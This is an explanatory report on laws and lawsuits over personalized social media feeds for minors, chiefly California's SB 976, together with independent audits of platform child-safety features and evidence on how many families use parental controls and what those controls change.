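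*Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025) also helped the states by upholding a Texas law that required websites to check visitors' ages if more than a third of their material was sexual and harmful to minors. The Court applied intermediate scrutiny, treating the burden on adults as a side effect of keeping minors from material they had no right to see. The ruling lets states require age checks for pornography, but it doesn't settle whether they may require them for a feed of posts about football and friends, which minors have a right to see.

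Unlike these cases, *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) involved recommenders. Texas and Florida had restricted large platforms' power to remove or demote users' posts. The Supreme Court sent both cases back because the lower courts hadn't considered the laws' full range of applications. But the majority explained that a platform expresses itself when it selects and orders posts according to its own standards, much as a newspaper does. In a footnote, it left open whether this also applies to a feed that responds only to what users do online.

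Lower courts have since ruled differently on different parts of similar laws. Nelson's opinion held that California's ban on showing minors the number of likes on a post was probably unconstitutional, because it depended on the content of the platform's speech and the state could have encouraged voluntary filters instead. The requirement that accounts be private by default applied whatever the posts were about, so the court used intermediate scrutiny and the requirement survived. In February 2026, according to NetChoice, a federal court in Virginia blocked that state's limit on minors' time on social media.

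Meta has nevertheless accepted a daily time limit in its settlement and, Calvert reports, agreed to hide like counts on teenagers' posts. A company can agree to terms that a legislature couldn't impose. Critics Calvert cites consider this a way around the First Amendment. It is also ordinary in settlements, but it means no court has ruled on whether the states could have required the same terms.

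### The lawsuits over SB 976

NetChoice challenged SB 976 soon after it became law in September 2024. The trial judge, Edward Davila, blocked the law's limits on notifications and its reporting requirement, but not its feed rules. In September 2025 the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, largely agreed but also blocked the ban on like counts.

The appeals court also decided that a trade association couldn't argue this case for its members, because whether a feed is expressive depends on how its algorithm works, and each member's algorithm works differently. Meta, TikTok and YouTube therefore filed their own suits on November 13, 2025, according to Daily Journal's *Social media giants relaunch fight against state's personalized-feed ban* (2025).

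In its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (Meta, 2025), the company says its feeds are edited compilations, like a newspaper's opinion pages. Employees write the content rules and design algorithms that favor material Meta considers high in quality and demote what it dislikes. Meta argues that because *Moody* protected such choices, California can't make it choose posts without regard to who will read them.

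Meta also relies on *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), in which the Supreme Court struck down Vermont's limits on using doctors' prescribing records to market drugs. Knowing an audience makes speech more persuasive, and the state can't restrict speech for being persuasive. Meta says that, by the same reasoning, a state couldn't forbid newspaper editors to choose articles for local readers or make a bookstore shelve its stock at random. Even if a teenager could find the same posts by searching, the government usually can't justify a restriction on speech by pointing to another way to find it.

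Meta also argues in the complaint, on safety grounds, that the Act would hinder it from demoting posts that upset some teenagers but don't break its rules. This argument has some force. The Act exempts age signals, so a platform can demote posts on a theme for all minors, and it can act on a teenager's express request. But it needs a 14-year-old's viewing history to notice that they have just seen 60 diet videos. Such a run is less likely without a personalized feed, though a teenager who follows a dozen diet accounts could still get one.

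California answered that the companies tell users, in effect, "we think you will find ______ interesting", but a prediction determines what fills the blank, and that choice is where editorial judgment would lie. The state also pointed out that SB 976 does not restrict moderation, so Meta can still remove whatever it objects to.

On August 5, 2026, Davila refused to block the state's feed rules. He described a personalized feed as a mirror that shows users their own apparent interests. A platform makes a moral judgment when it bans hate speech, but it can show someone a series of cat videos without its executives having any opinion about cats. The companies had argued that moderation and personalization could not be separated, but Davila found that they took place at different stages. He added that minors could still search for anything, and that further evidence could change the outcome.

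Later that month Davila also declined to suspend the rules during the appeal because the companies hadn't shown they would suffer irreparable harm, according to MLex's *Meta, Google, Tiktok lose bid to block California social media law* (2026). In September the companies asked the Ninth Circuit to block enforcement. California replied in October that personalized feeds are habit-forming and harm children, as MediaPost's *California To Court* (2026) reports. The court had not ruled by early December.

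NetChoice filed a similar challenge to New York's law in November 2026, asking a federal judge to block the rules on feeds and overnight alerts, according to *NetChoice sues to block New York’s social media feed rules* (2026). New York is in a different federal circuit, so the judge can consider the California rulings but doesn't have to follow them.

### Is ranking by engagement the platform's speech?

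Nelson places algorithms on a spectrum. Rankings at one end carry out editors' instructions or promote the platform's own message, and are probably speech. Rankings at the other end give users whatever their behavior suggests they want, and probably aren't speech.

One way to place a ranking on that spectrum is to imagine that the company changes its opinion of a post while the user's behavior stays the same. If the order doesn't change, the ranking isn't expressing that opinion. In the earlier example with equal weights for likes and saves, the dance video scored 0.12 and the history clip 0.11. If Meta came to think history more worthwhile than dancing, neither score would change, because both are predictions of the teenager's behavior.

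If Meta added 0.03 to any post it judged informative, the history clip would rise to 0.14 and go first. That bonus would express a view about the post. Meta already makes this kind of judgment, since its own description of Instagram's recommendations includes a rating of how informative a post is. Real rankings mix predictions about users with at least some judgments about posts, which is a problem for Davila's account because it treats the ranking stage as blind to content.

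Mixing opinion with prediction in a feed doesn't necessarily defeat SB 976. The statute would allow Meta to list posts from the accounts a teenager follows with the most informative ones first, because that order wouldn't use the teenager's data. Meta could still express its opinion of the posts without predicting what the teenager will like. Meta's best reply is that, under *Sorrell*, speakers may use what they know about an audience. But the drug companies in that case used data to better deliver a message they already had, while a feed built mostly on predicted likes has no message until the data is used.

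Davila's comparison of a feed to a mirror is too generous in one respect, because a feed reflects what people do, which isn't always what they want. That doesn't help Meta, because if a run of diet videos reflects neither the company's opinion nor the teenager's wishes, it is harder to say whose expression the law would suppress.

So the trial judge's conclusion seems right for the part of a ranking that predicts engagement, but too broad for a whole feed that is also ranked by quality. If the companies win in California by arguing that their recommendations are their own speech, parents who sue them may use that argument against them. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), a federal appeals court in Philadelphia relied on *Moody* to conclude that TikTok's recommendations were its own speech. It therefore held that the law shielding platforms from liability for users' posts did not bar claims by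 a mother over her 10-year-old daughter's death.

Even if the Ninth Circuit decides that personalized feeds are speech, the feed rules could survive. The 2025 opinion found that the Act's central definition doesn't depend on content, which points toward intermediate scrutiny. California would then have to show that restricting minors' feeds serves an important interest without burdening much more speech than necessary. Davila didn't reach that question because he found no protected expression.

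### Does a consent rule help parents or overrule them?

NetChoice argues that SB 976 "usurps the role of parents", but the California attorney general's office has described the law as giving "families a choice", according to Courthouse News. Nelson notes in the opinion that families who don't share California's worries can opt out.

The trade group also says of New York's rules that parents already have the tools to manage what their children see. That isn't true of Instagram's feed, where a supervised teenager can always switch back to recommendations. SB 976 lets parents refuse the recommended feed, which Meta's tools don't, because the company can't offer it unless a parent agrees.

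A parent who is happy with recommendations must now prove who they are to restore a feed their child used to have. Many parents will do nothing, whether or not they want a personalized feed, and their children will get the default. Suppose that in 100 families, 60 parents would refuse a personalized feed and 40 would allow it, and that only half of parents ever take a step that a law or an app requires of them.

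| Rule | Refusing parents who get their way | Allowing parents who get their way | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feed on unless a parent refuses | 30 of 60 | 40 of 40 | 70 |
| Feed off unless a parent consents | 60 of 60 | 20 of 40 | 80 |

If 60 parents were in favor instead, the totals would be reversed. On these assumptions, the consent rule serves more parents only if most would refuse. Ofcom's survey found UK parents almost evenly divided on whether social media does more good than harm. That is a different question, but the result gives no reason to assume a large majority either way.

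The objection from *Brown* is strongest for the 20 parents who would have allowed the feed but never got around to it. Their children lose it because of what California thinks parents ought to want. Without the law, though, the children of the 30 parents who would have refused the feed get it anyway, because Meta wants them to have it. When parents don't act, either the state or the company sets the default for them.

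A state could reduce this problem by requiring the app to ask parents during account setup, with no answer preselected. That would show more respect for parents who approve, but it would add another screen. The state would still need to set a default for teenagers whose parents never reply.

A parent's consent doesn't resolve the 14-year-old's separate complaint, because minors have speech rights of their own. A teenager may depend on recommendations to find things they wouldn't know to look up, or wouldn't want to look up on a shared device. SB 976 leaves every post available, so it takes away much less than the video game law did. But if a parent refuses consent, SB 976 gives the teenager no way to appeal, even at 17.

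California had planned to collect some of the evidence needed to test these claims. SB 976 required companies to report each year how many minors used their services and how many of those minors' parents had opted out of the restrictions. Davila blocked that requirement in the first round of litigation, and the state didn't appeal.

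## Do the advertised protections work when tested?

Much of the 14-year-old's protection on an ordinary evening comes from features that the platforms built and advertise heavily. Ma, Geissler and colleagues collected 352 press releases and safety blog posts from 2019 to 2024 for *Analyzing Social Media Claims regarding Youth Online Safety Features* (2025).

Outside researchers use test accounts to check whether the advertised protections work. Some try each feature and record whether it does what the company promised. Others run a child's account for a while and count what the recommender shows it. The results can differ, because a content filter can switch on correctly and still let a lot of unsuitable videos through.

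### Eighty-six features on four platforms

The broadest test of features is *Broken, Buried, or Missing* (2026), by Matsumoto, Béjar and colleagues at the Cybersafety Research Center, which New York University and Northeastern University run. According to i24NEWS's *Can you actually keep your kids safe online?*, the team tested 86 child safety features on Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube from December 2025 to June 2026. It used fake child and adult accounts. Engadget's *Half of social media child safety features don't work, report claims* describes three scenarios: a child using the app naturally, a teenager trying to get round a feature, and a malicious adult trying to get past a teenager's protections.

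To pass, a feature had to work as the company described, be something a child could realistically use, be on by default or easy to turn on, and withstand normal teenage behavior, according to Northeastern Global News' *Most social media child safety features fail the test, Northeastern research finds*.

Thirty-five features passed and 51 failed. The researchers classed 34 of the failures as broken, meaning that the feature existed but defeated its own purpose or was trivially easy to bypass. Twelve of those 34 were also buried, meaning that an average child would find them too hard to locate or set up. Another 8 were buried but not broken. The researchers classed the remaining 9 as missing because they couldn't trigger them even by following the company's instructions.

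The published counts for each platform differ slightly. The chart in the Northeastern article adds up to 50 failures, while the percentages in Duffy's *More than half of social media child safety features aren’t working* imply 51.

| Platform | Features tested | Failures in Northeastern's chart | Failure rate in press reports | Failures the rate implies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snapchat | 11 | 8 | 73% | 8 |
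| Instagram | 29 | 20 | 66% | 19 |
| YouTube | 22 | 10 | 55% | 12 |
| TikTok | 24 | 12 | 50% | 12 |
| Total | 86 | 50 | 59% | 51 |

The percentages are probably right, since they match the researchers' total. Neither version is a good ranking of the platforms by safety, because a feature that hides rude comments counts as much as one that controls the whole feed. Snapchat's rate is also based on only 11 features, so one more pass would lower it to 64%.

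### How strict was the test?

Meta called the audit "fundamentally flawed" and told Duffy that in most cases the researchers had misrepresented its features or given no evidence. If the results are recounted under a looser rule, with features that work but are hard to find counted as passes, 43 of the 86 fail, or half.

Meta also argued that some "missing" features may not have been triggered. For example, a warning screen for sensitive posts won't appear if the feed contains none. Excluding all nine missing features, and still counting the buried ones as passes, gives 34 failures out of 77, or 44%. So the headline figure of about three in five partly reflects strict criteria, but a large share would still fail under lenient ones.

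Some of those 34 are disagreements about what a feature is for. Instagram, YouTube and TikTok let users snooze the prompt to take a break, which the researchers counted as a failure. Meta and YouTube replied that the prompts work as intended, and that a child can't dismiss a limit set by a parent. Both descriptions are accurate, but a notice that a 14-year-old can dismiss is a reminder and shouldn't be advertised as a limit. *Many child safety features on social apps don’t work, report finds* (2026), The Star's reprint of a New York Times article, reports that when a teenager's YouTube account reached 60 minutes of short videos, the app offered a link to change the limit and a button to ignore it for the day. The two-hour limit in the Meta consent judgment is a different kind of feature, and Meta agreed to it after the researchers had finished.

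The audit left out parental controls, including some of the strongest tools, such as YouTube's option to set the Shorts time limit to zero, so its results are weak evidence about households where a parent has turned on supervision. In its reply, YouTube cited its own figure that 84% of parents who had used its supervised accounts agreed that the tools gave them confidence in their child's safety. That figure measures parents' confidence rather than what their children saw.

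The audit also calls for some caution because the Heat Initiative, a campaign group that wants more lawsuits against technology companies, supported and co-published it, and Béjar is the former Meta director who testified at the trial. These ties could have affected which criteria and examples the team chose. They are less likely to have affected the test results, because New York Times reporters replicated many of the findings. News coverage may have been harsher than the audit. Engadget corrected its article after implying that an Instagram contact feature was failing, when the researchers had found that it worked as intended.

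### Search suggestions on a minor's account

The finding most relevant to recommender systems is that TikTok suggested searches about self-harm and disordered eating to an account registered to a minor, after the researchers had used it to search for such material. TikTok is supposed to block minors from making these searches. Some of the suggestions included phrases the researchers had not typed, from the vocabulary of communities that promote anorexia.

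Suggesting search terms to teenagers is worse than just failing to block their searches, because the suggestions can teach them terms they didn't already know.

TikTok replied that its teen accounts have more than 50 safety features on by default, and that an internal review had confirmed they were working as intended. TikTok had nevertheless made a change by late June, after the researchers reported the problem. A Times reporter who then tried a teen account found the harmful search suggestions gone. But after a few searches about dieting, the page of suggested content filled with posts that celebrated extreme thinness and not eating.

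One reporter's test shows that a company can fix its search box while the feed next to it keeps recommending the same kind of material. It can't establish how many teenagers get similar recommendations.

When someone using a child's account began typing a restricted term, Instagram's autocomplete suggested deliberate misspellings that could get past the block. Misspellings also worked on Snapchat. YouTube's search restrictions passed, but the researchers gave a failing mark to its separate screen directing young users to support services, because a child could click away from it and continue. YouTube says a teenager who does so still sees only material rated as safe for their age. If that is right, this failure is much less serious than Instagram's, though each counts once in the total.

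### Instagram's tools in 2025

Fairplay's *Teen Accounts, Broken Promises* (2025), an earlier audit, covers Instagram in more detail. Béjar tested the app in March 2025 and tested it again in June and July with Cybersecurity for Democracy, an academic research group. They tested 47 of the 53 safety announcements on Meta's list.

The testers rated a tool red if Meta had withdrawn it, or if a teenager could evade it by accident or with less than three minutes' effort. A yellow tool worked but had an important limitation, such as being off by default. A green tool had to work, prevent harm rather than reduce it, benefit the wider community and be on by default.

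| Purpose of the tool | Tested | Red | Yellow | Green |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contact and conduct | 24 | 13 | 6 | 5 |
| Sensitive content | 8 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Time and compulsive use | 7 | 5 | 0 | 2 |
| Age checks, Teen Accounts and parental tools | 8 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Total | 47 | 30 | 9 | 8 |

The row for sensitive content matters most for recommendations. Three of its eight tools were supposed to change what Instagram recommends: the Sensitive Content Control, the "not interested" option and a set of rules for hiding more material from teenagers. Another three concerned searches. The other two were old tools for reporting that somebody seemed to be in distress, and Meta had removed them.

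The testers created new teenage accounts with the Sensitive Content Control at its strictest setting. Instagram still recommended sexual and violent videos. After the testers made the kinds of searches that Instagram's search protections are supposed to stop, it also began to recommend posts about suicide, self-harm and body image. Two weeks later, such posts were appearing in the home feed, Explore and Reels. When a tester marked a series of graphic injury videos as "not interested", Instagram showed the tester more of them, which fits what the UK teenagers interviewed by Winstone and colleagues said about that button.

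The linked parent's account, which listed only topics that the teenager had chosen, showed no sign of any of this.

The rating rules were strict, but the testers don't seem to have applied them consistently. The only time tools the appendix describes as working are an activity dashboard and Quiet Mode, which silences notifications. Users have to turn both on, so under the written rules neither should have been rated green. The testers seem to have made the opposite mistake with the recommendations reset. By elimination it must be one of the five time tools rated red, yet they note that they never tried the reset itself. This gap in the evidence matters because the reset is one of the few ways the 14-year-old can change the recommended feed directly.

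In 2025, 8 of 47 Instagram tools were rated green (17%), and in 2026, 10 of 29 passed (34%). These figures don't show that Instagram doubled its success rate, because the 2025 figure rises to 36% if yellow ratings also count as passes, and the two lists of features differ.

Meta called the 2025 findings misleading, while researchers at Northeastern corroborated them, according to a Reuters story in Daily Sabah (2025). However, Laura Edelson of Northeastern co-directs Cybersecurity for Democracy, and she and Béjar both co-wrote the 2026 audit. The two audits are better read as work by overlapping teams at two dates than as independent confirmation. Fairplay also used its results to argue for a US children's online safety bill that Cybersecurity for Democracy did not endorse.

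### How hard is it to turn personalization off?

In *Protection of minors on social media platforms* (2026), Germany's federation of consumer organizations (vzbv) tested the controls over ranking. Testers registered accounts for fictitious 13-year-olds on Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube between March 13 and June 1, 2026. None of the five platforms verified the age, and all five opened on a personalized feed.

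EU law requires the largest platforms to offer at least one recommendation option that isn't based on profiling and to make it easy to reach. The testers found what appeared to be such an option on every platform, along with something that discouraged people from using it.

| Platform | How to avoid the personalized feed | What gets in the way |
|---|---|---|
| TikTok | Turn off a switch in the settings or in a video's menu | A reminder that personalization is off appears at every refresh |
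| YouTube | Turn off the watch and search history | The home page shows no videos at all |
| Snapchat | Move a slider several taps into the settings | A pop-up warns that content will be "more random" and asks for confirmation |
| Facebook | Open a chronological list from the menu | The list can't be made the default |
| Instagram | Choose another version of each feed | The choice lapses when the app closes, and the navigation bar disappears from some versions |

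These options mostly worked, so vzbv was measuring how inconvenient they were. Inconvenience still matters because the personalized feed needs no taps. If a teenager gives up on YouTube's empty home page, that doesn't show they prefer personalized recommendations, since they may just want some videos to watch.

The testers also found TikTok's restricted mode, which hides material that may not suit all audiences, switched off on the 13-year-old's account. The account may still have had content limits, because all five platforms applied some settings based on the stated age. When the testers turned restricted mode on, the app asked them for a reason, which is odd when a 13-year-old is choosing a stricter filter.

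The campaigning organization vzbv believes all five companies are breaking Article 28 of the Digital Services Act, though it acknowledges that the Act doesn't require a non-personalized feed to be the default. Its observations about menus and pop-ups are more reliable than its legal conclusions because anyone with a phone can repeat them.

### What do child accounts get recommended?

Finding that a safety feature is broken or a setting is hidden doesn't show how much unsuitable material reaches a child. Fairplay says its audit doesn't measure this. Other groups have tried to measure it by letting accounts run and counting the unsuitable material that appears.

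Istook's *What Does a 13-Year-Old See on Snapchat in a Normal Week?* describes a test by ParentsTogether Action and the Heat Initiative, where Istook is president. The testers registered two accounts as 13-year-olds on clean Android devices. On each account, they followed 50 creators whom Snapchat recommended and watched recommended videos for six hours. Across the two accounts, they counted 256 videos about drugs or alcohol, 244 sexual videos (none with nudity), 95 that promoted violence or crime, and 53 about self-harm or suicide.

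Counting other categories, the testers considered 739 videos unsafe, or about one a minute. Istook doesn't mention how many videos the accounts saw altogether, so the unsafe share can only be estimated. If the average video played for 15 seconds, the accounts saw 2,880, and about a quarter were unsafe by the testers' definition. If it played for 30 seconds, about half were.

In *Our response to The Heat Initiative/ParentsTogether Action Report* (2026), Snap argues that two test accounts are too few and that they were not a true cold start, since the testers followed creators and apparently searched for sensitive topics. Snap also objects that the report's definition of unsafe content ranges from self-harm to plastic surgery, and that the sponsor's stated mission includes "catalyzing" litigation.

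The first two objections are strong. A ranking depends on what an account has already watched, so 739 videos on two accounts are far from 739 independent observations. If 22% of 13-year-olds' accounts received sexual videos, two accounts chosen at random would both receive them about 5% of the time. A result of two out of two is therefore compatible with a very wide range of true rates.

The complaint about definitions is weaker, because Snap also says that content in most of the categories breaks its own Community Guidelines. If a video breaks those rules, Snapchat shouldn't recommend it to a 13-year-old, even if it isn't among the most severe cases.

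A December 2025 survey by the Heat Initiative and its partners gives a better reason to doubt that the test shows a normal week. They asked 1,000 people aged 10 to 17 across the United States about unsafe experiences on Snapchat. Seven percent said they had seen content about self-harm or suicide there in the past year. The test accounts received such a video about every 14 minutes. If ordinary accounts got them anywhere near that often, far more than 7% of users should have noticed within a year.

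Several things could explain the gap. Many teenagers use Snapchat mainly to message friends and may watch few recommended videos. The testers may have counted milder material than the teenagers had in mind, and some teenagers may no longer notice or remember it. Snap's chief executive estimates that 20 million American teenagers use the app, so 7% would still be 1.4 million of them in a year.

Snap counters that, by its own figures, views of severely harmful material fell by about 71% worldwide between December 2025 and June 2026. That would be a large improvement, but without the starting level, a parent can't tell how much such material a 13-year-old still sees.

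Tests of Instagram raise similar problems. Fairplay cites a May 2025 test by the campaign groups Accountable Tech and Design It For Us in which every test account received sexual content. It also cites the Molly Rose Foundation, a British charity, which found that 97% of the Reels recommended to an account posing as a 15-year-old girl were likely to be harmful, particularly in large amounts. The 97% can include videos that would be harmless one at a time, so it can't be read as the share of posts that broke the rules. The figure also depends on what the account had watched before the count began, which Fairplay's summary omits.

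Meta said it disagreed with the charity's "limited methodology", and it had earlier dismissed a Wall Street Journal test as "an artificial experiment". According to Fairplay, Meta supplied no data with either reply.

Using fake accounts is a bigger limitation for some claims than for others. If a company promises that an app blocks something, a single fake account that receives it disproves the promise. But researchers need real teenagers' feeds to find out what most teenagers see. The internal Meta research that Reuters reported in 2025 is better evidence on that question because it examined what Instagram had shown real users.

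In *Measuring Risk* (2026), KGI, a research institute at Georgetown University, compared what Meta and TikTok told EU regulators about their protections with internal documents from American lawsuits. It found significant gaps between the protections described and how well they worked, partly because very few minors used some of them. In a second report, on Snap and YouTube, KGI concluded that platforms already collect and test the data needed to judge their protections but rarely publish the results.

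Meta responded to the 2026 audit by saying that teenagers with Teen Accounts are seeing less sensitive content. That may well be true, and Meta could show it by publishing the share of recommended posts that trained reviewers consider unsuitable in a random sample of teenagers' accounts, before and after the stricter settings applied.

### What passed, and why

The protections that most clearly worked in the 2026 audit are simple. Instagram automatically makes a teenager's new account private. TikTok puts anyone who gives an age under 13 into a view-only version of the app, without search or messaging. The child can't then sign up again on the same device with an earlier birth date.

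Edelson's explanation is that safe defaults work very well, and that for the youngest users it is better to remove a risky service than to restrict it. This is plausible because neither design depends on judging individual posts or on a child finding a menu. Children also can't get around these protections by misspelling a blocked word or dismissing a pop-up. By contrast, no tool meant to govern how users treat one another passed on any of the four platforms, and only about a third of the tools against compulsive use passed.

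Another default worked in Fairplay's tests. Changing protective settings on a supervised Teen Account, such as switching from private to public, required a parent's approval. Even partial protections like these depend on the platform having the right age, so Edelson recommends using children's real ages on their accounts, according to Children and Screens' *Do Social Media Child Safety and Content Moderation Features Work?* (2026).

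However, these successes mostly don't involve recommendations. A private account limits who can see the 14-year-old's posts but doesn't affect which posts Instagram shows the 14-year-old. TikTok's version for under-13s passed because it lacks certain functions, which doesn't establish that the videos it does show suit a young child.

Applying the same approach to a feed would mean leaving personalized ranking off by default, or giving the youngest children an allowlist.

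The audits concentrate on children's own accounts in social media apps. None reports a test of the 6-year-old's main screen, a family television signed in to a parent's account.

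## Do families use parental controls, and what do the controls change?

Parental controls help only the families that turn them on, even if the controls pass every test. Turning them on may not change how a teenager uses a service, and a change in use may not leave the teenager better off. There are plenty of figures on how many families use controls, though many come from industry-funded surveys or lawsuits. There is much less evidence about the controls' effects, and very little of it concerns recommendations.

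### Phones, tablets and televisions

The Family Online Safety Institute (FOSI), a US nonprofit whose members include Apple, Google and TikTok, surveyed 1,000 American parents and 1,000 children aged 10 to 17 in early 2025 for *Connected and Protected*. MadeForMums reports that 51% of parents used parental controls on their child's tablet. The share was 47% for smartphones, 38% for smart televisions and 35% for game consoles, according to *Parents are worried about their kids’ smartphone use* (Greenfield, 2025).

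More families rely on household rules than on parental controls. FOSI (2026) surveyed American and Australian families in spring 2026. Among those with access to a smartphone, 68% had at least one household rule about using it and 49% had controls on the device. *Balancing risk and reward* (2026), from Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, reports that most parents there had rules and many used controls.

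These figures probably overstate how many parents limit recommendations. The 2025 survey covered web filters, app restrictions, privacy settings, time limits, activity monitors, and limits on communication and spending. A parent could use all of these on a child's phone without influencing which video YouTube suggests next. The survey also excluded children under 10, so it doesn't show how many parents of 6-year-olds have set any limits on the television.

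Estimates also vary with who runs the survey and how. Smith Micro, which sells family safety software, found that 90% of American parents used "digital parenting technology". FOSI's figures are more believable, although TikTok helped pay for its surveys.

### Very few parents link accounts

The figures for supervised accounts are far lower. They come mainly from Christakis (2026), a pediatrician's expert report for the plaintiffs suing Meta, Snap, TikTok and YouTube. The report draws on the companies' answers and documents. In March 2025, 0.38% of young Instagram users in the United States had parental supervision. Snapchat's version, Family Center, had reached 0.33% of young users ten months after its launch.

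The share of teenage Facebook users with a supervised account was 0.15%, according to plaintiffs' filings cited by KGI. KGI also gives a figure of 0.0038% for Instagram, but it apparently read a fraction as a percentage. The correct figure would be 0.38%, or about four in every 1,000 teenagers on Instagram.

The share of parents who reported controls on a child's phone was therefore over 100 times the share of teenagers with a supervised Instagram account. The comparison is rough, because one figure comes from a survey and the other from company records, but there are good reasons for a large gap. A parent can set up controls on a child's phone once and cover every app on it. Instagram supervision needs the teenager's agreement, and the parent has to set up separate controls on Snapchat and TikTok.

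*Are online safety tools giving us false hope?*, by Parent Zone, a British organization that advises families, reports that switching on all of a platform's safety tools took an average of 79 minutes. At that rate, setting up five apps for a teenager would take more than six and a half hours. Almost a third of the tools had also changed within a year, so a careful parent would have to keep checking them. Stephen Balkam, who runs FOSI, told Greenfield that many parents admit to asking their children for help with the controls.

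The tools are also fairly new. An early Facebook engineer suggested in 2009 giving parents limited control over a child's account, but Meta didn't offer parental controls on Instagram until 2022 or on Facebook until 2023. The first version of Snapchat's controls showed parents a child's friends and recent conversations but didn't let them change any settings. According to Christakis, Snap had considered letting them do so but removed that power at its chief executive's direction.

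Parents' approval of a tool doesn't reliably predict whether they will use it. In a poll for Meta, Ipsos (2025) found that 94% of parents considered Instagram's Teen Accounts helpful, but the pollsters had just given them a summary of the product. A third hadn't heard of Teen Accounts before or weren't sure whether they had, and 22% said their teenager didn't use Instagram at all, according to the questionnaire for Ipsos' *Meta US Parents Survey* (2025).

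Low uptake also weakens one of Meta's arguments against minimum-age laws, because even a perfect tool can't do much for teenagers in general if it reaches few of them. Tech Transparency Project's *Inside Meta’s Global Playbook for Fighting Child Safety Laws* (2026) reports that in July 2025 Meta's head of child safety told a group of Australian parent influencers that supervision tools keep children safer than bans do. Four months earlier, only about one in 260 young American users had those tools switched on.

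### Defaults reach far more teenagers than options

Teenagers rarely turn on optional protections for themselves either. The table gives figures that TikTok and Meta supplied in the lawsuits for periods between January 2023 and March 2025, as Christakis reports them.

| Tool | On by default for under-18s? | Share using it |
|---|---|---|
| TikTok 60-minute daily limit | Yes | 77–91% |
| TikTok screen-time breaks | No | About 1.5% |
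| TikTok Restricted Mode, ages 13–15 | No | 0.6–0.8% |
| Instagram Quiet Mode | No | 13.5% |
| Instagram hidden like counts | No | 3.5% |
| Instagram "not interested" | A button, so it has no default | 2.9% |
| Instagram "take a break" prompt | No | 0.45% |

The percentages aren't strictly comparable, because the companies may have counted different groups of users over different periods. But the gap between the first row and the others is too large for these differences to explain.

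Between 20% and 43% of TikTok users said they would use screen-time controls, but only 0.29% used the first version, so low uptake doesn't show that teenagers dislike the tools. Lack of awareness explains part of the gap. According to KGI, TikTok found that 37% of users knew the tools existed, so most of those who knew about them still didn't use them. Before Instagram launched its break prompt, Meta predicted that 99% of teenagers would leave it off, which was almost exactly right.

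Quiet Mode did much better than the other options, possibly because Instagram prompts teenagers who are using the app late at night to turn it on. If so, asking at the right moment may raise uptake considerably without taking the choice away. This is a guess, since people may just like Quiet Mode more than being told to take a break.

PPC Land reports that the Meta consent judgment makes hidden like counts the default for users under 18. The feature is several years old, but making it the default could expand its use on Instagram from about 3.5% of users to most teenagers.

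Teenagers can keep watching past TikTok's default 60-minute limit by entering a passcode, and the limit still counts as switched on even if they do this every evening. The share of teenagers with the limit on fell from 91% in April 2024 to 84% in January 2025. Some may have turned it off, though a change in who was using the app could also explain the drop. An internal TikTok study cited by KGI found that 91% of users watched less than five seconds of the videos urging them to take a break.

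The settings that most directly affect recommendations are among the least used. Fewer than 1% of TikTok users aged 13 to 15 had Restricted Mode on. TikTok told EU regulators that 2.6 million people in the EU had filtered hashtags or keywords by March 2025, which would be less than 2% of its users there if it had 150 million.

### What Meta's Project MYST found

A study by Meta and the University of Chicago found that parental supervision had little effect on teenagers' compulsive social media use, according to ProPakistani's *Research Shows Parental Control Does Not Help Social Media Addicted Kids* (2026). The study, known as MYST, surveyed 1,000 teenagers and their parents. It became public in February 2026 during a trial in Los Angeles, where a young woman known as Kaley had sued social media companies over harm to her mental health.

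The wording read at the trial was more careful. American Bazaar quotes the study as finding "no association" between supervision, whether reported by parents or teenagers, and teenagers' "attentiveness or capability". Those terms seem to mean how deliberately teenagers used social media and how well they could control their use. Geo News' *Parental control ineffective to curb kids' social media addiction* reports that teenagers who had been through stressful events were less able to moderate their use. Mosseri, Instagram's head, testified that he wasn't familiar with the project, although a document seemed to show that he was.

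MYST is useful evidence, partly because Meta had no obvious reason to want this result. Meta was promoting supervision tools to parents and regulators, and in July 2026 it announced similar tools for Threads, its text-based network, according to MediaPost's *Threads Preps Parental Tools As Meta Faces Regulators* (2026).

But the survey can't show that Instagram's supervision feature is ineffective. At the uptake Meta reported for March 2025, a random sample of 1,000 teenagers would include about four who used it. Most of the supervision in the study must have been something else, such as household rules, controls on a phone or a parent looking over a shoulder. A survey of 1,000 families also can't distinguish a correlation of about 0.06 from zero, so it could find no association even if supervision had a small benefit.

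### Why families who choose controls are different

A more serious problem is that many parents start to supervise because a child is already struggling. Suppose that 400 of 1,000 teenagers are prone to compulsive use, and that parents supervise half of them but only a third of the other 600. Suppose also that supervision cuts the rate of compulsive use by a fifth in both groups.

| Compulsive users | Supervised | Unsupervised |
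|---|---|---|
| Prone to compulsive use | 80 of 200 (40%) | 100 of 200 (50%) |
| Less prone | 16 of 200 (8%) | 40 of 400 (10%) |
| Everyone | 96 of 400 (24%) | 140 of 600 (23%) |

Every group in the table gained from supervision, but a survey that compared only the totals would find no benefit. MYST may have missed a real effect in this way, or there may have been little effect to find. Researchers can't tell which from a survey taken at one point in time unless they can measure and adjust for everything that leads parents to supervise.

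Comparisons between families can also overstate the effect of restrictions. In a Gallup survey described in Piedmont Exedra's *5 things parents should know about social media’s impact*, children whose parents restricted screen time spent 1.8 hours a day less on social media than those whose parents strongly disagreed with doing so. FOSI likewise found that parents who reported less screen time for their children were more likely to use controls. Restrictions may have caused some of the difference, but parents who set limits often differ in other ways. They may have more free time or an easier relationship with their child, or their child may be less interested in screens and so easier to restrict.

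The Institute for Family Studies, a US research group, published an analysis with Gallup in which heavy social media users at first appeared to have worse mental health. That difference disappeared when the researchers compared young people with similar self-control and parenting.

The Gallup and MYST results don't necessarily conflict, because Gallup measures hours and MYST measures self-control. A parent who takes a 14-year-old's phone away at nine o'clock will reduce the hours, but the child may be no better at putting it down before then.

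Comparisons between supervised teenagers and others on Instagram may soon become even harder to interpret. Meta has to introduce the two-hour daily limit within six months, and some parents will then turn on supervision just to give their teenager more time. If supervised teenagers end up spending longer on Instagram than others, that won't mean supervision made them want to use it more.

### What experiments have measured

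Randomly assigning the control avoids the problem, because worried families are then no more likely than others to get it. Technology companies constantly run such experiments, showing a new feature to a random group of users and comparing them with everyone else.

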